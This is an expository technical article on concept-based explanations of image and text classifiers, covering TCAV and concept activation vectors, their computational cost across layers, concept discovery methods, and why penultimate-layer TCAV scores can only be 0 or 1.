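# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: what they cost to compute, and whether the penultimate-layer shortcut stays faithful

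## How concepts are located and tested inside a network

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained neural network relies on in terms people already have, such as stripes, a necktie, or an irregular streak in a mole. They address a shortcoming of saliency maps, which colour the pixels of a single picture by their influence on the network's output. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network relied on the stripes, the colour, or the outline. With a concept-based method, an analyst can test the influence of stripes directly, and for the whole class of zebras at once.

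The most influential of these methods is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using zebras and stripes as a running example. It requires no retraining, and a few dozen example pictures can define a concept, even one that isn't among the labels the network learned. Later disputes about how much computation is needed and which layer to use mostly stem from particular steps of this procedure.

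### Cutting a network at a layer

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations. A layer with $m$ activations has an $m$-dimensional activation space, in which each input picture is a point. In image networks the activations usually form a grid with several channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long vector. At the end, the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

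The gradient of a logit with respect to a layer's $m$ activations is a list of $m$ slopes, one per activation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation rises slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass from the logit to the layer computes all $m$ slopes.

Any layer $l$ divides the network into a feature part $f_l$, which maps an input $x$ to the activations $f_l(x)$, and a head $h_l$, which maps those activations to the logits. The network's logit for class $k$ is then $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. The analyst can choose any layer, and the head shrinks from nearly the whole network near the input to what may be a single linear map near the output.

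### From example pictures to a score

To test "striped" for the class "zebra", the analyst collects photographs of striped things, which need not be zebras, and a random set of other photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the feature part up to layer $l$, then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped examples from the random ones with a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept to test the class "dumbbell". They found "arms" more important to it than the other concepts they tried, in line with earlier work in which a picture generated from a dumbbell neuron included an arm.

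There are several ways to compute the vector. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that sets its boundary using the examples closest to it; logistic regression is another common choice. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the random examples from the average activation of the concept examples. This difference-of-means vector has several names. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two versions, PatternCAV and FastCAV. FastCAV instead subtracts the average of all the examples, concept and random together, which shortens the vector without changing its direction. SignalCAV, used in *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), also reduces to a difference of means when each example either has the concept or lacks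 it.

With a CAV in hand, the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ for one input is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

The middle expression describes the experiment of moving the picture's activations a tiny step in the "striped" direction, running the head on the result, and measuring how much the zebra logit changes. In practice, one computes the right-hand side, which is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. A positive value means that the step raises the zebra logit for this picture.

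The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity. With $X_k$ for the set of zebra pictures,

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the push raises the zebra logit for 90 zebra pictures out of 100, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the concept direction favours the class, a score near 0 usually means that it works against the class, and a score around 0.5 means no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that raises the logit slightly on every picture scores 1, while a concept that raises it a great deal on 70 pictures in 100 scores 0.7. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead, but the sign-based score became more popular.

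### Why one run is not enough

A linear classifier can find a boundary between almost any two sets of images, so even two random sets produce a CAV and a score. For a real concept, the result still depends on the random set, because different random images shift the boundary slightly. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would support opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

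Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit many times, "typically 500", each time against a new random set. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score's distance from 0.5 with how much the scores vary between runs. If the scores vary too much to rule out a true value of 0.5, the analyst discards the concept for that layer. In their zebra experiments, the test removed the concept "dotted" at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, although it had scored high for zebras there.

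Later studies use fewer repetitions and vary the comparison. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses 30 random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted to separate one set of random pictures from another. The average score of these random CAVs, which the paper calls the null, is often very close to 0.5, but this isn't guaranteed. Aslam and colleagues also use 30. Each repetition requires another CAV and another round of dot products, so running 30 instead of 500 saves substantial computation.

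More data removes only part of the instability. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of a logistic-regression CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The score may still be unstable. If a concept has hardly any effect on a class, its sensitivities are close to zero, and small changes in the CAV flip their signs. Schnoor and colleagues describe the result in such cases as a coin flip that a better CAV does not fix. Averaging over many runs does make the reported score more stable, which is the practical reason to repeat the test.

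### Readable from a layer, or used by the head

CAVs have two uses that are easy to confuse. The first is to test whether a concept can be read from a layer. CAV accuracy measures this as the share of held-out examples that the linear classifier correctly sorts into "concept" and "random". Kim and colleagues plotted this accuracy layer by layer and found that colours are easy to read throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rises towards the output. The second use is to test whether the prediction depends on the concept, which requires the sensitivity.

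Neither result implies the other. The analyst adds the classifier, and the head may not use the direction it finds. If the gradient is orthogonal to the CAV, the sensitivity is zero however accurate the classifier is.

High CAV accuracy does not establish whether a network uses a concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested it for three features that should be irrelevant: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the photograph. CAV accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent, so the network carried the information, yet many of the TCAV scores were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence that the network ignores rulers, because a noisy test can miss a real effect. When they retrained the CAVs on randomly flipped pictures, more of the scores reached significance, but the results remained inconclusive.

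### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can test only the concepts somebody thought of. Concept discovery starts from the activations instead and looks for directions that recur in them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main methods solve versions of one problem. Take $n$ pictures of a class, record their $p$ activations at a layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$. Then look for two smaller matrices with

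$$A\approx UV^{\mathsf T}$$

where $V$ has $k$ columns and $U$ has $k$ entries per picture. The columns of $V$ are the concept directions, together called the dictionary, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept goes into one picture. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be:

- ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) clusters the activations of image segments and takes the cluster centres as concepts, so that each segment gets exactly one.
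- ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) and CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) use non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds every activation vector by adding concepts and never by subtracting them.
- A sparse autoencoder trains a neural network to compute $U$ from $A$ and lets only a few entries in each row differ from zero.

Each column of $V$ can then replace a CAV in the sensitivity formula, and ACE and ICE both rank their concepts by TCAV score. With a small dictionary, $UV^{\mathsf T}$ fails to reproduce a substantial part of $A$. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Fel and colleagues report a relative error of 0.57 with non-negative factorisation and 0.66 with clustering.

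### The penultimate layer and its several names

Fel and colleagues measured those errors at the penultimate layer, where the only remaining part of the head is a linear map from the activations $a$ to the logits. The logit of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot a+b_k$, with the weight vector $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ both fixed.

Two results for "the penultimate layer" of one network may concern quite different heads, so anyone comparing papers should check which activations were used. Fel and colleagues use "last layer" and "penultimate layer" for the same thing. ResNet-50 ends with three blocks (layer4.0, layer4.1 and layer4.2), an average-pooling step that averages each channel over the grid, and then the linear map. Aslam and colleagues take the output of average pooling as penultimate, which fits the definition. Nicolson and colleagues use the word for layer4.1, which is followed by another non-linear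 block, and run no TCAV on layer4.2 because nothing non-linear follows it. In the language model RoBERTa, the standard classification head itself contains a non-linear step, so Aslam and colleagues move the cut inside the head, to a dropout layer after that step. Dropout switches off random activations during training and does nothing afterwards.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. "The network recognises zebras by their stripes" is plausible without any test, and it would be just as plausible if the network relied on the grass in the background instead.

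Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check independently. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made the captions unreliable to varying degrees, and trained four networks on the results. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this ground truth for the two classes they report, cabs and cucumbers. They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the noise levels and asked them to rate the importance of the picture and the caption. Participants judged correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants saw no TCAV scores, so the study doesn't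 fairly compare the two methods, but it does make it hard to treat a reader's confidence in an explanation as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Concept scores can mislead in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the melanoma network were meaningless, even though irregular and atypical features of a mole scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. The CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when random pictures were used as the comparison. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the comparison was moles that lacked the feature, but the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then suspiciously similar.

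Testing faithfulness properly requires knowing how the model uses a concept, not just how the concept and class are correlated in the data. To make this possible, Nicolson and colleagues use synthetic images whose classes cover every combination of shape, colour and texture, so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using the concepts correctly. For ordinary networks, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing a concept from the activations and observing how the output changes.

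These methods test a concept at one layer, but the analyst usually wants to know about the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, though they acknowledge that testing all of them may be computationally infeasible. Aslam and colleagues propose computing scores only at the penultimate layer, which takes less computation, and using them to represent the rest of the network's final block. A score computed there could be perfectly faithful to the last linear map and still misdescribe what the network does with stripes a few blocks earlier. Can the penultimate layer represent earlier layers, and if so, how far back from the output?

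## Counting the operations when many layers are probed

A substitute for the earlier layers is useful only if testing those layers directly takes too much computation. Most of the computation in a TCAV study goes into fitting the concept vectors and computing the sensitivities, and researchers who want to reduce it disagree about which of the two takes more. That depends on the number of concepts, layers and random sets, and on how much work the program repeats unnecessarily.

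### How many vectors a study needs

Each CAV is fitted for one layer, one concept and one random set, so a study of $C$ concepts at $L$ layers with $R$ random sets needs $L\times C\times R$ vector fits. Kim and colleagues plotted scores for nine internal layers of GoogLeNet. Testing the three textures they compared for zebras at all nine layers, with their usual 500 random sets, would take 9 × 3 × 500 = 13,500 fits. For Inception V3, a later image classifier, they plotted scores for only the last three layers.

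Using fewer random sets reduces the number of fits, but adding concepts and layers soon offsets the saving. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 random sets, but it tested 48 visual patterns at 13 layers of the image classifier ViT-B/16, which makes 18,720 vectors. Comparing the results with CAVs fitted to random pictures adds another $L\times R$ fits, the same number as one more concept would add.

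The product doesn't include the number of classes, because a CAV depends on a layer's activations and not on any logit. The same "striped" vector can be used for both zebras and tigers.

### The cost of one run

Aslam and colleagues give a formula for one concept, one layer and one random set. With $F_l$ for the cost of a forward pass and $B_l$ for the cost of a backward pass to layer $l$, it reads

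$$Q_{\mathrm{TCAV}}=O\big(\mathcal T(M,D_l)+N\,(F_l+B_l+D_l)\big)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\mathcal T(M,D_l)$ is the cost of fitting the vector to $M$ concept and random examples, each with $D_l$ activations.
- $N F_l$ pays for running the $N$ pictures of the class through the network.
- $N B_l$ pays for $N$ partial backward passes, which start at the logit and stop at layer $l$.
- $N D_l$ pays for the dot products between the $N$ gradients and the vector.

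The formula leaves out the forward passes that the $M$ examples need before anyone can fit a vector to their activations. It also leaves out part of the forward pass that precedes the backward pass. Aslam and colleagues define $F_l$ as the computation needed to reach layer $l$, but the forward pass has to continue to the logit, where the backward pass starts. The forward pass therefore takes the same amount of computation for every layer, while the backward pass takes more for layers closer to the input.

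At the penultimate layer, whose activations number $D_p$, the passes over the class pictures drop out for a reason that the next section proves, and the cost becomes

$$Q_{\mathrm{E\text{-}TCAV}}=O\big(\mathcal T(M,D_p)+D_p\big)$$

Aslam and colleagues print $D_l$ here, but the fit takes place at the penultimate layer, so they probably meant $D_p$. Their statement that the gain is largest when $D_l\ll D_p$ also looks like a slip, because moving the fit to the penultimate layer saves the most when the earlier layer has many more activations ($D_l\gg D_p$).

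### What the runs can share

The gradient in the sensitivity formula doesn't depend on the concept, so a program can compute it once for each picture and layer, store it, and reuse it for every concept and random set. Multiplying the first formula by $L\times C\times R$ would therefore greatly overstate the necessary work.

Layers can share work too. A backward pass applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the logit. On its way to the earliest layer under study, it has to compute the gradient at each later layer, so one pass per picture covers them all. If $F$ is the cost of a full forward pass and $B_{\text{first}}$ that of a backward pass to the earliest layer, the whole study of one class costs about

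$$N\,(F+B_{\text{first}})+\sum_{l} C R\,\big(\mathcal T(M,D_l)+N D_l\big)$$

plus one forward pass for each distinct concept or random picture. In the GoogLeNet example with 100 zebra pictures, a program that starts afresh for each of the 13,500 vectors makes 1.35 million forward and backward passes. A program that stores its gradients makes 100 of each.

The passes take the same amount of computation no matter how many concepts are added, while the computation for fitting grows with $C\times R$, so with enough concepts, fitting the vectors takes most of the computation. This is an inference from the formulas, not a measurement. A study of two or three concepts in a very large network could still spend most of its time on the passes.

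The same inference partly settles the disagreement about the bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues focus on fitting the vectors. Aslam and colleagues object that the sensitivities still take a lot of computation even when the vectors take little. Their objection is right for a program that recomputes its gradients for each vector, or for a study with few concepts, but it is much less convincing for a large study with stored gradients.

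### Three ways to fit a vector

For $n$ examples with $d$ activations each, Schmalwasser and colleagues give these costs:

- Training a linear SVM takes $O(\max(n,d)\cdot\min(n,d)^2)$.
- Stochastic gradient descent, which approximates the SVM by adjusting the boundary after one example at a time, takes $O(Tnd)$ for $T$ passes over the examples.
- A difference-of-means vector takes $O(nd)$, because it only requires adding up the activations.

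Concept studies nearly always have far fewer examples ($n$) than activations ($d$). Fitting the SVM then takes $n^2d$ operations, $n$ times as many as computing a difference of means. Doubling the number of examples therefore quadruples the operations for the SVM but only doubles them for the difference of means.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, so $n=120$. ResNet-50's last convolutional output has $d=100{,}352$ activations. The SVM bound is therefore 100,352 × 120², or about 1.4 billion operations, compared with about 12 million for the difference of means. The table gives the same calculation for ResNet-50's activations after average pooling and for a late layer of EVA-02-L/14, a large image classifier.

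| Layer | Activations $d$ | SVM | Gradient descent, $T$ passes | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, after pooling | 2,048 | 29 million | $T$ × 0.25 million | 0.25 million |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional output | 100,352 | 1.4 billion | $T$ × 12 million | 12 million |
| EVA-02-L/14, late layer | 1,049,600 | 15 billion | $T$ × 126 million | 126 million |

These figures show how the operation counts scale, but they don't predict run times, because $O$ notation hides constant factors that differ between solvers. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried three implementations and found gradient descent the fastest for their purposes, so they used it for the SVM vectors in their comparison. They could therefore expect to observe a gap closer to $T$ than to 120.

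Probing earlier layers as well as the last can multiply the number of operations by more than the number of layers. The five layers of ResNet-50 that Schmalwasser and colleagues probed have 341,197 activations on average, more than three times as many as the last of the five has. Since all three operation counts for fitting are proportional to $d$ here, fitting vectors at all five layers takes about 17 times as many operations as fitting them at the last one. ViT-B/16 has roughly the same number of activations in every layer, and fitting vectors at all 13 takes about 12 times as many operations as at the last.

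Cheap vectors also change what dominates the rest of the bill. With 100 class pictures, the dot products for one vector at ResNet-50's last convolutional output take about 10 million operations, nearly as many as the difference of means itself. Here too the algebra offers a saving. If $\mu_C$ is the average activation of the concept examples, $\mu_r$ that of a random set, and $g$ the gradient for one picture, then

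$$g\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_r)=g\cdot\mu_C-g\cdot\mu_r$$

If all concepts share the same random sets, a program can compute $g\cdot\mu_C$ once per concept and $g\cdot\mu_r$ once per random set, then subtract the results for each pair. Rescaling the vector to unit length doesn't change the sign of the dot product, so the TCAV scores stay the same. For 48 concepts and 30 random sets, this reduces the number of long dot products per picture and layer from 1,440 to 78. The method doesn't work for an SVM, because its boundary depends on both sets of examples jointly.

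### Memory and average pooling

Storing the activations can be as big an obstacle as processing them. One fit uses 120 examples, and at four bytes per number, their activations at the EVA-02-L/14 layer take 120 × 1,049,600 × 4 bytes, or about 0.5 GB. Storing the activations for 48 concepts and 30 random sets, with 60 pictures in each, takes nearly 20 GB for this layer alone.

To compute a difference of means, the program can add each picture's activations to a running total and then discard them, which leaves one list of about 4 MB for each set of pictures. An SVM solver needs the individual examples repeatedly, so the program must either store their activations or compute them again.

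Average pooling reduces both memory and computation. ResNet-50's last convolutional output is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, which flattens to 100,352 numbers. Averaging each channel over the 49 positions leaves 2,048. This divides every count in the table by 49, although computing an SVM vector from pooled activations still takes more operations than computing a difference of means on the full grid.

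Part of the saving credited to the penultimate layer comes from pooling, which an analyst could also apply to the activations of an earlier layer. Pooling discards information about position. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) count this as an advantage in *CRAFT*, because methods that factorise the unpooled grid can treat grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as different concepts. That seems right for textures, but pooling could blur a concept defined partly by its position, such as the dark corners in the melanoma photographs.

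### Extra work when the concepts are discovered

Concept discovery replaces the $L\times C\times R$ vector fits with one factorisation for each class and layer. Each factorisation returns all of a class's concept directions and needs no random sets. But the number of factorisations grows with the number of classes, because the usual methods repeat the procedure for each class. Covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes at five layers takes 5,000 factorisations.

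Each factorisation is a substantial computation. Exact non-negative factorisation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, so CRAFT approximates it. It holds one factor fixed, solves a convex problem for the other, then swaps them, and repeats until it reaches a local minimum. Each update multiplies the activation matrix by one of the factors, which takes about $n\times p\times k$ operations for $n$ pictures, $p$ activations and $k$ concepts. Fel and colleagues used 16,000 pictures per class in their comparison of discovery methods. With that many pictures and the 25 concepts that CRAFT uses, one multiplication takes about 0.8 billion operations on pooled ResNet-50 activations and 40 billion on the full grid.

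CRAFT can also split a concept that remains hard to understand. It selects the 10 per cent of image crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, so each concept the analyst splits adds another, smaller factorisation.

The discovered concepts then need importance scores. TCAV's gradients would be the cheap choice, since one backward pass serves all the concepts. The developers of CRAFT argue that these gradients are noisy, and noisier the farther the layer is from the output. They use total Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output involves a given concept. A random mask $M$ scales each concept in a picture by a factor between 0 and 1, the program rebuilds the activations from the scaled concepts, and the head turns them into an output $Y$. The index for concept $i$ is

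$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb V_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb V(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the mask values of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance that remains when those values stay fixed and only concept $i$ varies.

The underlying decomposition has $2^k$ terms, one for each set of concepts that might interact, which is about 34 million for CRAFT's 25 concepts. CRAFT avoids computing them individually by using the Jansen estimator, which in its standard form changes one concept's mask value at a time and averages the squared changes in the output. With $s$ starting masks and $k$ concepts, that requires about $s(k+1)$ runs of the head per picture, or $26s$ for CRAFT. Each run is one small linear map at the penultimate layer, but a run from several blocks earlier includes every layer in between, so Sobol scores require much more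 computation for layers closer to the input.

Shapley values can cost far more. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a completeness score $\eta$, which measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when the head receives only what the concepts convey. Computing it requires training a mapping $g$ from concept scores back to activations; they use a small network with 500 hidden units. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, gives each concept its Shapley value, a weighted average of what it adds to the completeness of every possible subset $S$ of the other concepts. For $m$ concepts, the standard formula is

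$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,m\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation needs $\eta$ for all $2^m$ subsets: 1,024 for ten concepts and about 34 million for 25. Each subset needs its own training run because $\eta$ is defined using the best mapping for that subset. Yeh and colleagues note that training only $g$ takes much less computation than training a whole new head, but according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), even this can take a long time.

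Considering all those subsets can reveal concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that combines $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts by exclusive or, so its answer depends on whether the number of "yes" values is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. A method that examines concepts one at a time can miss all of them, while the Shapley formula gives each an equal share.

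In practice, researchers estimate ConceptSHAP values from a limited number of subsets. *Beyond Rewards* (2022), a study of behaviour in multi-agent systems, follows Yeh and colleagues in using KernelSHAP for this. Sampling requires less computation, but according to *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), approximations may slightly violate the properties that make Shapley values attractive.

### Paying again at every training step

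An analyst who explains a finished network does these computations once. In concept-guided training, developers use concept sensitivities to steer the network as it learns, for example by penalising reliance on a ruler in a skin photograph. Each update changes the weights, and therefore the activations and gradients. A vector fitted before the update may no longer point towards the concept, so the developers have to refit it, possibly for every batch of training images.

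Monitoring a network during training multiplies the work. Schmalwasser and colleagues recomputed CAVs for ResNet-50 after each epoch (one full pass through the training data), at four layers and with 100 random sets. This required 400 vectors per concept per epoch, and each epoch contains thousands of batches.

Developers can avoid some of this by freezing part of the network. If training changes only the head after layer $l$, the activations at $l$ stay the same and the old vectors remain valid, though the gradients still need updating. When the whole network changes, the penultimate-layer formula still removes the passes over the class pictures, which is why Aslam and colleagues expect the computation saved per batch to add up. But the concept and random examples must still pass through almost the entire network to produce fresh activations. The formula leaves out these passes, which have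 to be repeated each time the vectors are refreshed during training.

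## What can be proved about the penultimate layer

The class score is linear in the penultimate layer's activations, so every class picture has the same gradient there. This removes the passes over the class pictures from the cost formula, but it also changes what a TCAV score can measure. For discovered concepts, the linearity is useful because it makes some importance scores exact.

### Why the score can only be 0 or 1

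Aslam and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 1. It requires an affine head, meaning a linear map plus a constant, such as the final map $w_k\cdot a+b_k$. Each activation's slope is its fixed weight, so the gradient is $w_k$ for every picture, and the sensitivity to a concept with vector $v_C$ is

$$S_{C,k}(a)=\nabla_a(w_k\cdot a+b_k)\cdot v_C=w_k\cdot v_C$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the picture's activations. If $w_k\cdot v_C$ is positive, every picture of the class has positive sensitivity and the TCAV score is 1. Otherwise no picture does, and the score is 0.

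Consider a layer with three activations, class weights $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and a concept vector $v=(0.6,0.8,0)$. The dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4, so the score is 1. If a different random set turned the vector by about 13 degrees, to $(0.4,0.917,0)$, the dot product would be 0.8 − 0.917 = −0.117 and the score would be 0. The sign changes after a turn of about 10 degrees, where the score switches directly from 1 to 0.

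At the penultimate layer, the score can't measure the share of pictures that respond positively, because all the pictures respond identically. The dot product still gives the size of the response. Since the head is affine, a step of any length $\epsilon$ along $v$ changes the logit by exactly $0.4\epsilon$, so an analyst can compare concepts by this change after scaling all vectors to the same length. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a software library for explaining networks, describes a function that returns both a sign-based and a magnitude-based score.

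The theorem also applies to any earlier layer followed only by affine steps. The average pooling after ResNet-50's last block is affine, so the score for that block is also 0 or 1 in any single run.

### What an average over random sets measures

Published scores at these layers can still lie between 0 and 1 because researchers average over many random sets, each of which produces a vector that scores 0 or 1. The average is the share of vectors whose dot product with the class weights is positive, so it reflects uncertainty about the concept vector, not variation between the pictures of the class. This interpretation is a deduction from Theorem 1, but it can be checked against some published numbers.

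Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on networks that classify hair in celebrity photographs as blond or non-blond. With SVM vectors at the last block of Inception V3, the scores for the non-blond class had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which match 16 ones and 14 zeros. At the last block of ResNet-50, the reported 0.967 and 0.183 match 29 ones and one zero. DenseNet-121 has a non-linear step after its last dense layer, and the scores at that layer had a mean of 0.452 and a standard deviation of 0.340, which is too small for a list of zeros and ones.

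The 0.533 is an average over 30 vectors. All of the non-blond faces responded positively to neckties for 16 of the vectors and none did for the other 14, so theّ figure does not mean that about half of the faces respond to neckties.

A model from Schnoor and colleagues shows how such an average behaves. They treat the sensitivity of one fixed picture as a normally distributed quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples used for the vector. The probability of a positive sensitivity is then

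$$P(S>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At most layers $\mu$ and $\sigma$ differ from picture to picture. At the penultimate layer all pictures share one gradient, so the formula applies to the entire class and gives the expected TCAV score.

The expected score therefore depends on how many examples the analyst uses. If $\mu/\sigma=0.05$, the expected score is 0.69 for vectors fitted to 100 examples, 0.84 for 400, and 0.98 for 1,600. A reader who treats the score as a measure of importance would conclude that the concept had become much more important, even though the network and the concept are the same in all three cases.

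Using more pictures of the class can't make the score more stable either. At ordinary layers, the sensitivity changes sign from run to run only for pictures where it is close to zero, which Wenkmann and Garreau call "borderline points". The other pictures keep the score partly stable. At the penultimate layer, either every picture is borderline or none is. When the mean sensitivity is zero, a single-run score has a variance of 1/4, which Schnoor and colleagues note is the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

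The t-test also becomes a count of signs. With 30 random sets and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a concept passes if at least 21 vectors agree on the sign. If all 30 agree, the standard deviation is zero and the t-statistic has no finite value. Such agreement shows that the choice of random pictures doesn't affect the sign. If every run uses the same concept pictures, though, it doesn't reveal whether those pictures were badly chosen.

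### A comparison of average logits

With a difference-of-means vector, the penultimate-layer result has an even simpler meaning. With $\mu_C$ and $\mu_r$ again for the average activations of the concept and random pictures, the dot product is

$$w_k\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_r)=(w_k\cdot\mu_C+b_k)-(w_k\cdot\mu_r+b_k)$$

An affine function of an average equals the average of the function's values, so the first bracket is the average class logit of the concept pictures and the second is that of the random pictures. "Striped" scores 1 for "zebra" exactly when the striped pictures have a higher average zebra logit than the random pictures.

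Anyone can make that comparison by running both sets through the network and looking at the outputs, without a concept vector, a gradient or access to the activations. With a standard SVM, the concept vector is a weighted sum of the examples at or inside the margin around the boundary, so the dot product instead compares weighted average logits over those examples alone. That may be one reason SVM scores vary more between random sets.

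A higher average logit for pictures that contain a concept doesn't show that the concept caused the increase. In the celebrity photographs, according to Aslam and colleagues, about 99.35 per cent of people with blond hair wear no necktie. They compared pictures with and without neckties, obtained a score of 1 for the non-blond class at the pooled layer, and took the high scores as a sign that the vectors had found the right direction. But very few people in the necktie pictures are blond, so a network that used only hair would also give those pictures a higher average non-blond logit, and the score would again be 1.

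The identity also applies across layers. The average logits of two sets of pictures do not depend on where the analyst cuts the network, so every layer with an affine head gives the same difference between them. With difference-of-means vectors from the same pictures, ResNet-50's last block and its pooled activations must therefore have identical scores, and their agreement is no evidence about earlier layers. SVM vectors lack this guarantee because an SVM can weight the examples differently when fitted to the full grid than when fitted to the pooled activations. At Inception V3's pooled layer, all 30 SVM vectors gave a necktie score of 1, compared with 16 of 30 one step earlier.

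### Probabilities instead of logits

The proof also requires the output to be a logit. Analysts don't always use one: the source code of InterpretDL, a library of explanation methods, includes options for taking gradients of the logits, the probabilities or the loss. Probabilities come from the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results. Write $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$ and $s_j=w_j\cdot v$ for the sensitivity of its logit. The sensitivity of the probability of class $k$ is

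$$\nabla_a p_k\cdot v=p_k\Big(s_k-\sum_j p_j s_j\Big)$$

The sum is an average of all the classes' sensitivities, weighted by their probabilities for the given picture. With three or more classes, this average can be above $s_k$ for one picture and below it for another.

Suppose that a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by 0.4 and the tiger logit by 1.0, and lowers the horse logit by 1.0. For a picture with probabilities of 0.5 for zebra, 0.4 for tiger and 0.1 for horse, the probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. The sensitivity of the zebra probability is then 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05, so more stripes lower the zebra probability, because they raise the tiger logit more. If the zebra probability is still 0.5 but tiger has 0.1 and horse 0.4, the weighted average is −0.1 and the sensitivity is 0.25. A TCAV score based on probabilities can therefore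 take values between 0 and 1, even though the sensitivity of the zebra logit is 0.4 for both pictures.

Only the classes in between behave like this. If "striped" raises the logit of one class more than that of any other, the probability of that class rises for every picture. With two classes, the formula reduces to $p_1p_2(s_1-s_2)$, whose sign is again the same for every picture but may differ from that of $s_1$. A concept can raise a class's logit and still make the class less probable if it raises the other logit more.

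Another weakness of logits is that the probabilities don't uniquely determine them. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits of a picture by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. In the example, such a change could lower all three sensitivities by 0.5, to −0.1 for zebra, 0.5 for tiger and −1.5 for horse. The zebra score would fall from 1 to 0 while every probability stayed the same. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore, in principle, have opposite scores. One remedy is to test the difference between two logits, such as zebra minus tiger. Subtracting the logits also cancels the shift, and the difference is still affine in the activations, so Theorem 1 applies to it.

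### Heads with a non-linear step

The language model RoBERTa has a classification head that isn't affine. A post on a forum for machine-learning developers, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, reproduces its code. The head takes the activations of the text's first token and applies dropout, a dense layer (a linear map plus a constant), tanh, and dropout again. A linear map then produces the logits.

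Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out towards both ends, so its slope depends on the text. Write $D$ for the dense layer's weight matrix and $t$ for the outputs of tanh. The gradient at the start of the head is then

$$D^{\mathsf T}\big[(1-t^2)\odot w_k\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Since $t$ changes from text to text, so does the gradient, and Theorem 1 fails.

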